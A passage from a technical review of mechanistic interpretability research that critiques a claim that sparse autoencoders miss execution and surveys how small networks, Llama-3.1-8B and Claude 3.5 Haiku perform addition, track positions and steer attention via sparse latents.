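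Each saved copy of a matrix is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and training traces a path through that space. Xu applied PCA to the path and counted the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. Within the first 20 to 30% of training, the count settled at about 3 or 4, although Xu also gives it as 2 to 3 and as 3 to 5. The count was similar for every starting point, but the directions differed. Xu calls the subspace these directions span the "execution manifold" and treats it as where the computation happens.

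Xu also compared training on batch A and then batch B with training in the reverse order. More than 92% of the difference between the two results lay outside the subspace. The subspace still captured more of the difference than a random subspace of the same size did, nearly ten times as much early in training and about twice as much late in training. Xu interprets this to mean that the thousands of other directions absorb interference between training steps, so the core computation can develop undisturbed.

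Xu trained plain ReLU sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on intermediate activations. Typically, three to five latents out of several hundred correlated strongly with the number of markers or the positions of the marked tokens. Zeroing these latents hardly reduced accuracy. The drop was largest early in training, when the model was still inaccurate, and negligible from the middle of training onwards. Xu concludes that SAEs capture auxiliary routing structure but do not isolate execution, which remains distributed across the manifold.

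### Why the conclusion goes too far

The ablations support the narrower claim that the latents tracking marker count and position contributed little to accuracy in these networks. Xu chose those latents because they tracked those variables, and reports no search for latents that track the sum, a partial sum or one of the marked numbers. If another latent had been active exactly when the answer was 1, the experiment would not have detected it.

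Xu also doesn't report the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE reconstructed the activations badly, the sum might lie in the part it failed to capture, and another dictionary might have captured it. Comparing dictionary sizes could settle this, but Xu reports no such comparison. Xu also reports no ablation of randomly chosen latents, so it's unclear whether zeroing the selected latents did more damage than zeroing any other three to five.

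Redundancy could also hide a latent's causal role. Xu describes zeroing latents one at a time, and accuracy would stay the same if another latent carried the same information.

The small effect also makes it hard to call these latents the routing mechanism. If the network misses any one of the four numbers in the example, the answer changes (to 6 without the 3, 4 without the 5, 2 without the 7, and 7 without the 2). Removing the information that heads use to find the markers should therefore reduce accuracy sharply. Unless the network has another way to find them, the latents correlate with routing but do not carry it out. Xu comes close to this reading by calling them "peripheral correlates" of the task.

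In a model that handles different numbers of markers, the marker count could be an input to the addition rather than part of the routing. An attention head takes a weighted average, so if the network stores numbers along a line, equal attention to 3, 5, 7 and 2 gives 4.25. To recover the sum, 17, the network also needs the count, which is four.

The argument also compares two different spaces. The execution manifold describes how the weights moved during training, whereas the SAE decomposes the activations. If training moves all 16,384 entries of a matrix along one straight line, the path is one-dimensional, but the total change can still affect all 128 directions of the activation. A computation can therefore be spread over many activation directions even when the weights followed a simple path.

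A low component count isn't specific to learning either. In a long random walk through a space with many dimensions, the kth principal component explains a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component explains 61% and the first six explain 90%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. Xu uses random subspaces as a baseline for the batch-order measurement but gives no such baseline for the path. Xu also doesn't report testing whether the network still works when it keeps only the weight changes inside the manifold.

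In networks without MLP blocks, routing and execution can't be fully separate. Suppose the task is to add two marked numbers modulo 8, and attention only fetches them, with weights that don't depend on their values. Each number then adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible answer. Let g(v) be the amount v adds to the score of 0 minus the amount it adds to the score of 4. Since 0 + 0 and 4 + 4 both equal 0 modulo 8, g(0) and g(4) must both be positive. But 0 + 4 = 4 requires g(0) + g(4) to be negative, which is impossible.

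Some nonlinear step therefore has to combine the numbers, and in an attention-only network the only candidates are the attention weights and any normalisation. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) gives some evidence that attention weights can do this. In a one-layer transformer trained to add four numbers modulo 31, the combined query-key weights had a cosine shape, which is typical of a known method of modular addition. Xu's terms also overlap, because the "routing coordinates" along which attention sharpens lie inside the execution manifold.

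### What a decisive version would measure

A stronger experiment would use several dictionary sizes and report, for each, the reconstruction error and the network's accuracy with the reconstruction in place. It would compare every latent with the marker positions, the count, the individual numbers, the partial sums and the answer. It would then ablate groups of latents, separately and together, and compare the damage with that from ablating equally active random groups.

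Paired inputs could separate routing from execution. Changing the last marked number from 2 to 4 leaves the markers where they are but raises the sum to 19, so the answer becomes 3. If a set of latents carries execution, copying its values from the new input into the old one should change the answer from 1 to 3. If the markers instead move to new positions but still mark the same four numbers, the latents that record positions should change, and those that represent the sum should not.

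Researchers could run the same tests on transcoders, but only in networks with MLP blocks. Xu also trained such networks but did not try transcoders on them. Their weight paths showed no clear collapse to three or four dimensions. Ideally, researchers would already understand how the network adds, so that they would know which variables to look for.

### The Fourier solution to modular addition

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the weights of small transformers to work out how the models add numbers. The models turned each number into a position on a circle and added the numbers by adding their angles. They also showed grokking, meaning that they fitted their training examples long before they could answer new ones.

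With a modulus of 8, each step on the circle is 45 degrees. The numbers 3, 5, 7 and 2 sit at 135, 225, 315 and 90 degrees, which add up to 765. That is two full turns plus 45 degrees, which is the position of the number 1. Taking the remainder needs no separate operation, because a full turn ends where it started.

A network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. For two numbers a and b and modulus p, with w = 2πk/p for a whole number k called the frequency, it can use the identities

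cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of a and b, and the attention and MLP layers combine them. The score of each possible answer c is a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency w. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer.

Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. With a modulus of 97 and only frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, a gap of 0.002. Adding frequency 21, which takes 21 steps around the circle for each increase of one, raises the correct score to 2 and the best wrong score to about 1.82, so the gap grows to about 0.18.

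The frequencies differ between networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares a transformer with two MLP networks on addition modulo 97, using one random seed. In the transformer, five frequencies account for 98.5% of the energy in the number embeddings, while in the MLP networks the top five account for about 75%. The MLP networks share frequencies 6 and 21, neither of which is among the transformer's five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) projects the weights onto sines and cosines throughout training to track how such frequencies emerge. Each of the resulting coefficients has a clear role in the addition, unlike the principal components of Xu's weight paths.

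Circles do not fix the whole algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes in the settings or the starting weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms, or to several running in parallel. They call the method with the products above the Clock. In their alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying their parts. For the cosines, the sum before averaging is

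cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

The result points to half the angle of the sum, possibly with the sign reversed, so the MLP has to double the angle. It can do so by approximating an integral:

∫ |cos(θ/2 + φ)| cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) cos θ, for φ from −π to π

Here θ = w(a + b), the angle of the sum. ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value, and each neuron contributes one narrow strip of the integral, at its own φ. As with the ten neurons that approximate x², the useful quantity is the weighted total of the neurons' outputs, which no single neuron computes.

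*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks do not have distinct circuits. Researchers who want to use modular addition as a test case with a known answer would therefore still have to establish how their own network combines the numbers.

### Why circles are hard for sparse codes

A latent contributes a multiple of one fixed direction, but a circle takes up two dimensions. Suppose a network stores the numbers 0 to 7 as evenly spaced points on a circle. A dictionary could have four latents, for the positive and negative halves of the cosine and sine axes. Even numbers lie on an axis and need one active latent, while odd numbers need two, so L0, the average number of active latents, is 1.5. A dictionary with eight latents, one for each number, has an L0 of 1.

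Sparse training therefore favours cutting the circle into arcs. This also holds when the network uses several circles. A single direction can include 41's position on every circle, so for modulus 97 a dictionary with 97 latents could reconstruct every number's embedding exactly with an L0 of 1. Each latent would have a clear description, such as "the number is 41", but none would correspond to a sine or a cosine.

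Whether those latents are the wrong ones depends on the step. The Clock's addition step reads sines and cosines, which are the same few variables for all 97 numbers, so the latents for single numbers don't match what it uses. At the output the situation is different. The score of answer c is

Σ [cos(ws) cos(wc) + sin(ws) sin(wc)]

where s is the sum and the total runs over the frequencies. This is the dot product of the activation with the direction for c, so a latent for "the sum is 41" would lie along a direction that the output layer reads. Ablation alone couldn't distinguish these cases. Removing the latent for 41 would delete the number's position on every circle, and the answer would suffer wherever in the network that happened.

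Researchers can put the arcs back together by grouping related latents, which makes the group the unit of interest. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. This grouping revealed circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes a similar result on synthetic data containing spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, where no single latent captured a whole curved shape but a group could.

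No study appears to have trained an SAE or a transcoder on one of these small modular-addition networks and compared its latents with the known sines and cosines. The nearest comparisons use other methods. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) looks for directions that matter to later computation and interact sparsely, and labels those it finds in a modular-addition transformer by their frequencies. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) derives directions from the gradients of a network's outputs with respect to its weights, and compares them with the known Fourier components in a transformer with only two key frequencies, 1 and 12. Training an SAE on that transformer would fill the gap and take little compute.

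### How Llama-3.1-8B adds

Ordinary addition is the best-understood example in a language model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of numbers up to 100. They found that the model converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle on which it represents the months.

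They located the steps with DAS, this time learning subspaces of up to 16 dimensions instead of single directions. The number of months to add reaches the last token around layer 15. Just before the layer 18 MLP, patching the subspace for the starting month controls the answer almost perfectly. Just after that MLP, the success rate of patching the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, and patching the answer now works. Attention has already brought the inputs to the last token, and the MLP combines them, so routing and execution happen in separate components.

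DAS can find directions that a network does not normally use, but two further experiments make that unlikely here. Feucht and colleagues patched the result of 6 + 8 into prompts about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they patched month prompts into plain sums instead, the model answered with the expected number or that number plus 100, such as 14 or 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Two prompts that both lead to March, one through 3 and the other through 15, gave different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

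Some wrong answers came from the later step of converting the sum back to a month. For month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. Execution here thus has at least two steps, and the addition can succeed when the conversion fails. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the conversion works.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible, selecting those in the layer 18 MLP whose output directions lay largely within the subspace for the sum. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, passed their threshold. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of this smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold had probably excluded some neurons that help with those.

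The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds in a pattern that repeats whenever the sum rises by 10. Each group writes a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo that group's period. When the sum is 22, as in four hours after 18:00, the period-2 group indicates an even number, and the groups with periods 5, 10 and 20 each indicate a remainder of 2. The longer periods help distinguish 22 from 2, 42 or 62.

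Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of its input, one of which first passes through a smooth nonlinear function. This suits addition because a neuron can respond only when both numbers have the right values. In one neuron from the period-5 group, the first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large for six hours after 15:00, for example. About 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for each input in this way for months, weekdays and hours, but in plain addition both readings respond to both numbers.

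The groups of neurons make the answer more precise in combination. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd sums from even ones, probability moved from the correct answer to the numbers next to it.

They also trained linear probes to read these periodic components from plain sums and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only when they made the components ten times as large as normal. This is weaker evidence than the neuron ablations, since such large values may not occur when the model runs normally.

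These results complicate an earlier report by Engels and colleagues that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for weekdays and months when adding. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found the month circle at the token naming the month, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. Both findings could hold if changing a month's position on its circle changes which number enters the sum, while the addition itself uses other coordinates. Latents that divide the month circle into arcs would then describe something real about the model without explaining how it adds.

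### Matching latents in transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for counterparts of the 28 neurons in three transcoders for the same MLP: one of their own with 262,144 latents, and two from Llama Scope with 32,768 and 131,072. They selected latents by the criterion that Feucht and colleagues had used for neurons, which gave 50 latents in their own transcoder and 48 and 87 in the two from Llama Scope. The selected latents had the same periods as the neurons.

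In the largest Llama Scope transcoder, 63 of the 87 latents had decoders with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the output direction of one of the neurons (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activity of these latents had an average correlation of 0.78 with that of their matching neurons. The other 24 latents matched less well, and only ten of them were active on any addition prompts.

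To test their effect, Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted the latents' contributions from the MLP's output:

| What they removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 selected latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched latents | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | Almost no change |

Removing all 87 latents did nearly as much damage as removing the neurons. A sparse dictionary can therefore contain latents that account for most of an arithmetic step, so Xu's result does not hold for all dictionaries. These results don't show that transcoders succeed where SAEs fail, because the networks and tasks also differ, and Xu did not look for latents that represent the sum.

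Removing the 63 latents causes a 19-point loss and removing the 24 causes almost none, but removing both groups causes a 64-point loss. About 45 points of that loss therefore appear only when both groups are removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the causal effect to the neuron-aligned latents and consider the other 24 artefacts of incomplete training. The combined result makes that hard to accept without further evidence.

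The groups may carry overlapping information, so that each can partly make up for the loss of the other. Alternatively, ablating one group may remove much of the correct answer's lead over other numbers without changing the network's answer, so that a small further loss could sharply reduce accuracy. Consistent with this, subtracting twice the contribution of the 63 latents reduced accuracy to 43.7%. Measuring the correct answer's lead instead of accuracy would help to separate the explanations. Under either one, a group of latents can look irrelevant when ablated alone and still matter in combination, a possibility that Xu's ablations leave open.

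The subtraction tests what the latents write, not how they compute it. Most of the 63 latents write in nearly the same directions as the neurons, so removing their contributions has much the same effect as reducing the neurons' activations. But a neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of its input, whereas a transcoder latent applies a threshold to one. Latents and neurons can therefore produce matching outputs on most sums and still respond differently to an unusual activation.

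To find the latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski also relied on the subspace that Feucht and colleagues had already located. Their experiment shows that the transcoder contains latents for the addition step, but it does not show that someone starting from the transcoder would have identified that step.

### Addition latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues started from the latents, using a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". To find out what each latent responded to, they plotted its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A latent that responds to sums in a certain range appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a particular pair of final digits appears as a regular grid of points.

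The graph has two main paths. One uses approximate sizes. Latents for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a latent for a sum near 92. The other uses final digits. A latent that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a latent for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95. The researchers describe the latents in the middle as entries in a lookup table, because each links a combination of inputs to a property of the sum.

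The same group at Anthropic found the latent for 6 and 9 active in texts that contain no explicit addition. One was an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Suppressing the latent had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the later latents for the sum. Replacing it with the latent for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as 9 + 9 = 18 would suggest.

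This is good evidence that the latent carries a step of the computation. It has the expected inputs, acts through identifiable later latents, and replacing it changes the right digit in a new context. Such latents can also contribute intermediate results. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, latents for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also contribute to later latents that help produce 27.

The graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it does not show how information about 36 and 59 reached the equals sign. It describes execution with the routing already done, which is nearly the reverse of what Xu concludes about SAEs.

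Whether Haiku stores a table is less certain. The ten possible final digits can also be represented as points on a circle with period 10, and latents for individual digits would then correspond to arcs of that circle. Replacing the latent for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 would change the final digit from 5 to 8 in either case. The interventions show which variable the model uses at this step, but not whether it computes that variable by lookup or by combining periodic components, as Llama-3.1-8B does.

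Such variables can also be found without a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kinds of units among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to the answer, so a neuron that only correlated with a digit would not score well. One neuron in layer 21 tracked the final digit of the sum, and another in layer 28 tracked the tens digit. At least for these two variables, the model had single neurons that matched the descriptions of Haiku's latents.

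## Latents that track position, attention and other bookkeeping

Xu found SAE latents that tracked marker counts and positions, and saw this as a weakness of the method. Language models have many such latents. Some change which positions attention heads attend to, while others track how long a sentence has run or how certain the next prediction is. Whether finding them is a failure of the method depends on how the network uses them.

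### Latents that steer attention

When a latent is active at a token, its decoder direction becomes part of the residual stream there. Each attention head in the next layer multiplies the stream by the matrix W_Q to form the token's query and by W_K to form its key. A latent can therefore change which tokens the current token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to it.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated both effects from the weights alone, without running any text. For a latent i with decoder direction d_i and a head whose queries and keys have n entries, they computed

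q_i = norm(d_i) W_Q

k_i = norm(d_i) W_K

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √n

where norm is the normalisation that the layer applies before attention. A high s_ij means that a token where latent i is active tends to attend to tokens where latent j is active. A softmax then turns each latent's scores into shares that add up to 1, as if the latent had to divide its attention among all the latents in the dictionary.

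Liu and Deng used these shares to define two roles. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention in at least one head to ten latents. For example, a latent that gives 60% to one latent and 4% to each of nine others qualifies, with a total of 96%. A key hub receives an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten latents that attend to it most, also in at least one head. A latent that receives 95% from one latent and 1% from each of nine others does not qualify, because its average is 10.4%.

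The table shows how many latents met each criterion, averaged over all layers, and how many met looser versions.

| Model | Query specialists (over 95%) | With a threshold of 25% | Key hubs (over 25%) | With a threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 69.0% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 79.7% | 6.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 28.8% | 0.85% | 3.6% |

To check that these latents affect attention when the model runs, Liu and Deng removed each one on the text where it was most active. They compared the effect with that of removing a latent of similar decoder length that was active at the same token but met neither criterion in any head. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention by a median KL divergence of 0.01 to 0.25, depending on the layer, while removing the comparison latent changed it by less than 0.002. Shifting a head's attention between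 two tokens from 60/40 to 48/52 gives a divergence of about 0.03. Removing a key hub changed the average attention from later tokens by only about 0.001, but this was typically 9 to 37 times the effect of removing the comparison latent.

The criteria therefore pick out latents that steer attention. The percentages are less certain, because the calculation normalises each decoder direction as if it were the whole residual stream. If two latents each make up a tenth of the length of the vector at their token, their interaction contributes only a hundredth of the calculated score. A calculated lead of 10 over a rival latent, which would bring about 22,000 times as much attention, then shrinks to 0.1, which brings only 1.1 times as much. Liu and Deng found that leaving out the normalisation hardly changes the ranking of the latents. However, the thresholds depend on the size of the scores as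 well as their order.

Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The method compares each latent with the whole dictionary, but in a real run a latent competes only with the few hundred that are active in the text. The method also checks only the next layer, so it misses latents that later layers read. Liu and Deng think dictionary size partly explains Llama's low figures. Its SAEs have 32,768 latents, compared with 16,384 for Gemma 2 9B, so each latent competes with more latents. The larger dictionary may also split one direction among several latents, each with a weaker score.

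### Latents tied to particular words

In their first experiment, Liu and Deng looked for latents that connect directly to the vocabulary. They multiplied each decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, to see which tokens each latent promotes. One latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

Liu and Deng counted a latent as token-coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores strongly favoured a few tokens. On average, 24.0% of latents met all three criteria in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of each measure in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma 2 9B, raising the thresholds to the 75th percentile reduced the share to 10%, and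 lowering them to the 25th increased it to about 50%.

The pattern across layers was more stable. In Gemma, token-coherent latents were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama, hardly any early latents promoted a coherent set of output tokens, but more than half of those in the final layer did. Many early Llama latents had encoder directions that matched a coherent set of input tokens. Llama has separate vectors for input and output tokens, whereas Gemma uses the same vectors for both, which would explain why the two kinds of latent are easier to tell apart in Llama.

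Removing a token-coherent latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for a similar latent that failed the tests. These latents have the direct effect that their tokens suggest. A latent that fails can still be meaningful. A latent for legal writing, for example, might slightly raise the scores of thousands of words, or affect the output only through later layers.

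The latents involved in attention overlap with those that represent word meaning. In Gemma, token-coherent latents generally had lower attention scores than the others, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. In Llama's early layers, the latents that detected input tokens could have higher attention scores than the rest. A latent for "freezer" could both represent the word and help a later token attend to it.

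### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some latents are active far more often than expected in a sparse code. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B. Other researchers had suspected that these dense latents were by-products of training and had tried to remove them with an extra penalty.

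To test this, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

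This shows that dense latents reflect structure in the activations, but not that the network uses that structure. An SAE will also learn structure that later layers ignore, as Chughtai and Bushnaq argued.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't fall below zero, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a single variable that can be positive or negative. For example, if a network stores position in a sentence as a number from −1 to 1, one latent can represent the negative values and the other the positive values.

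Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents by what they track. Position latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Sentence and paragraph trackers appear mainly in the first ten layers, while whole-text trackers appear throughout the model. The paragraph trackers did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted, which suggests that they track real paragraph boundaries. The evidence for position latents is a correlation of at least 0.4 in absolute value, which does not establish what the model uses them for.

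Context latents have no fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a second language model to judge which topic each continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents work like registers marking which topic is active. A label based on a latent's strongest examples across many texts would miss this, because the latent may mark a different topic in each one.

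Ablation gives the clearest result for latents linked to the model's uncertainty. One pair of these latents in layer 25 lies largely in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, so it has little direct effect on any token's score. But ablating the pair made the output probabilities less evenly spread. This effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the final normalisation at its original scale.

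This suggests that the pair works through normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. A large contribution in a direction to which the output matrix gives almost no weight therefore shrinks everything else. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which give the first a probability of 0.88 if there are no others. If the extra contribution halves both scores, the probability falls to 0.73. The latent makes the prediction less certain without favouring either token, so looking at the tokens it favours would not reveal this function.

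Other dense latents are more closely tied to content, with some responding to nouns, verbs and other meaning-carrying words, and some promoting tokens that start with a particular letter. The letter latents make up about 20% of the dense latents in layer 25. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of all dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, or combinations of dense ones that the SAE has not separated. Training for sparsity does little to separate quantities that are nearly always active together.

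### A count that decides the answer

In some tasks, position is itself the content the model has to process. Suppose a text breaks its lines at 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", adding a space and the word brings the line to 46. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should predict a line break instead. To predict correctly, it has to use the character count, the line width and the length of the next word.

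Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line. They used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of its latents track this number. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than any single range does.

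The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing the curve, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but hardly changed elsewhere. Replacing the current count with another within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses the count, whereas the correlations in Gemma could not establish whether that model used position.

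Attention heads then compare the count with the line width. The current token's query carries the count, and the key at the previous line break carries the width of the line that ended there. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. With an offset of five, a count of 45 would align with a width of 50, and a count of 95 with a width of 100. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width.

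One of these heads gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish these cases, and their combined output represents the number of characters left. Later latents compare this number with the length of the expected next word. Some raise the probability of a line break when the word is too long, and others lower it when the word just fits.

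The count is bookkeeping, but it is also an input to the calculation. The head compares values in the part that decides where to attend, so a mechanism usually associated with routing does some of the computation. The latents represent this step's inputs and outputs, while the rotation itself is in the head's weights.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the task with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they probed for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. An attribution graph led them to the right quantities. They then found the curve a simpler description than the latents, which split it into many pieces and so add what they call a "complexity tax". Automatic labels may not help to identify latents that track line position. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the task on open models, compares such latents with their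 automatic labels and uses the mismatches to show where the labels fail.

### Why a head looked there

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which gives them the opposite weakness from Xu's dictionaries. For some prompts, choosing where to attend is most of the task. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model picked that word out of the earlier text.

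Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain such choices. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the product of the residual streams at two tokens. If SAEs describe each stream as a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_i · W_QK d_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

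Here a_i is the activation of latent i at the attending token, b_j is the activation of latent j at the token it attends to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If the two latents have activations of 2 and 3, and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This calculation gives each pair's contribution on a particular text, while Liu and Deng's uses the weights to give the pair's potential contribution.

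The researchers also had to find out which heads carried each connection in the graph. In a graph made only of transcoder latents, a connection can pass through a different head, or none, in every layer it crosses. With 16 heads per layer, five layers allow 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. With this change, connections through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and they may hold only for the text under study.

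In the Aunt Sally example, some heads first carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the latents for names of aunts and uncles only from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

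They needed to intervene on about 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention patterns are free to change, which would also make routing latents look unimportant in ordinary ablations.

In another example, the attention heads themselves detect whether a colour fits an object. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and activates latents for plausible properties. Another group attends when they do not fit, and activates latents for statements that don't fit. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question,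 but found no clear sign of this.

Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in only the queries of these heads changed where they attended and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum. An ordinary attribution graph would show information moving from "banana" to the answer in both cases, but not the comparison that determined the answer.

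These explanations are still partial. A high score leads to attention only if it exceeds the scores of other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the latents that kept attention away from those tokens. Their labels for heads apply to the prompts they studied, but a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of texts, according to work on HeadVis, a tool for examining heads that Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

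### Sparse replacements for attention

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several preliminary attempts at Anthropic to build sparse replacements for attention layers. They first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't get the training to work well.

Jermyn and colleagues had more success with the multitoken transcoder, whose latents become active at one token, move to others, and contribute to the output there. Each latent moves according to its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The researchers trained such transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model and found many latents with clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

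They then allowed each latent to use only one head. For the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active latents, and its latents were harder to interpret. This suggests that the model spreads a single attention behaviour over several heads, much as superposition spreads a feature over several neurons. Some behaviours may also extend across layers, because an SAE trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs with the same error.

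A multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it describes what information moves and where, but not why. To explain the patterns, Jermyn and colleagues trained pairs of latents, one for the query and one for the key, so that a pair adds to the attention score when both are active. They had trouble reproducing the original patterns even to within a normalised error of 0.25 while keeping few latents active. However many pairs they trained, all but about a thousand contributed almost nothing. Those that did contribute dealt with repetition, such as finding an earlier surname.

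*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) starts from existing latents before and after an attention layer, and describes a head with rules that link a latent at one position to a latent at another. For example, a rule might be that a certain pair of latents makes an output latent more likely to activate. Like Kamath and colleagues' method, this approach depends on the quality of the latents it starts from.

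So far, sparse dictionaries have been better at describing what information attention heads move than at replacing the process that determines which positions they attend to.

### Routers that choose between experts

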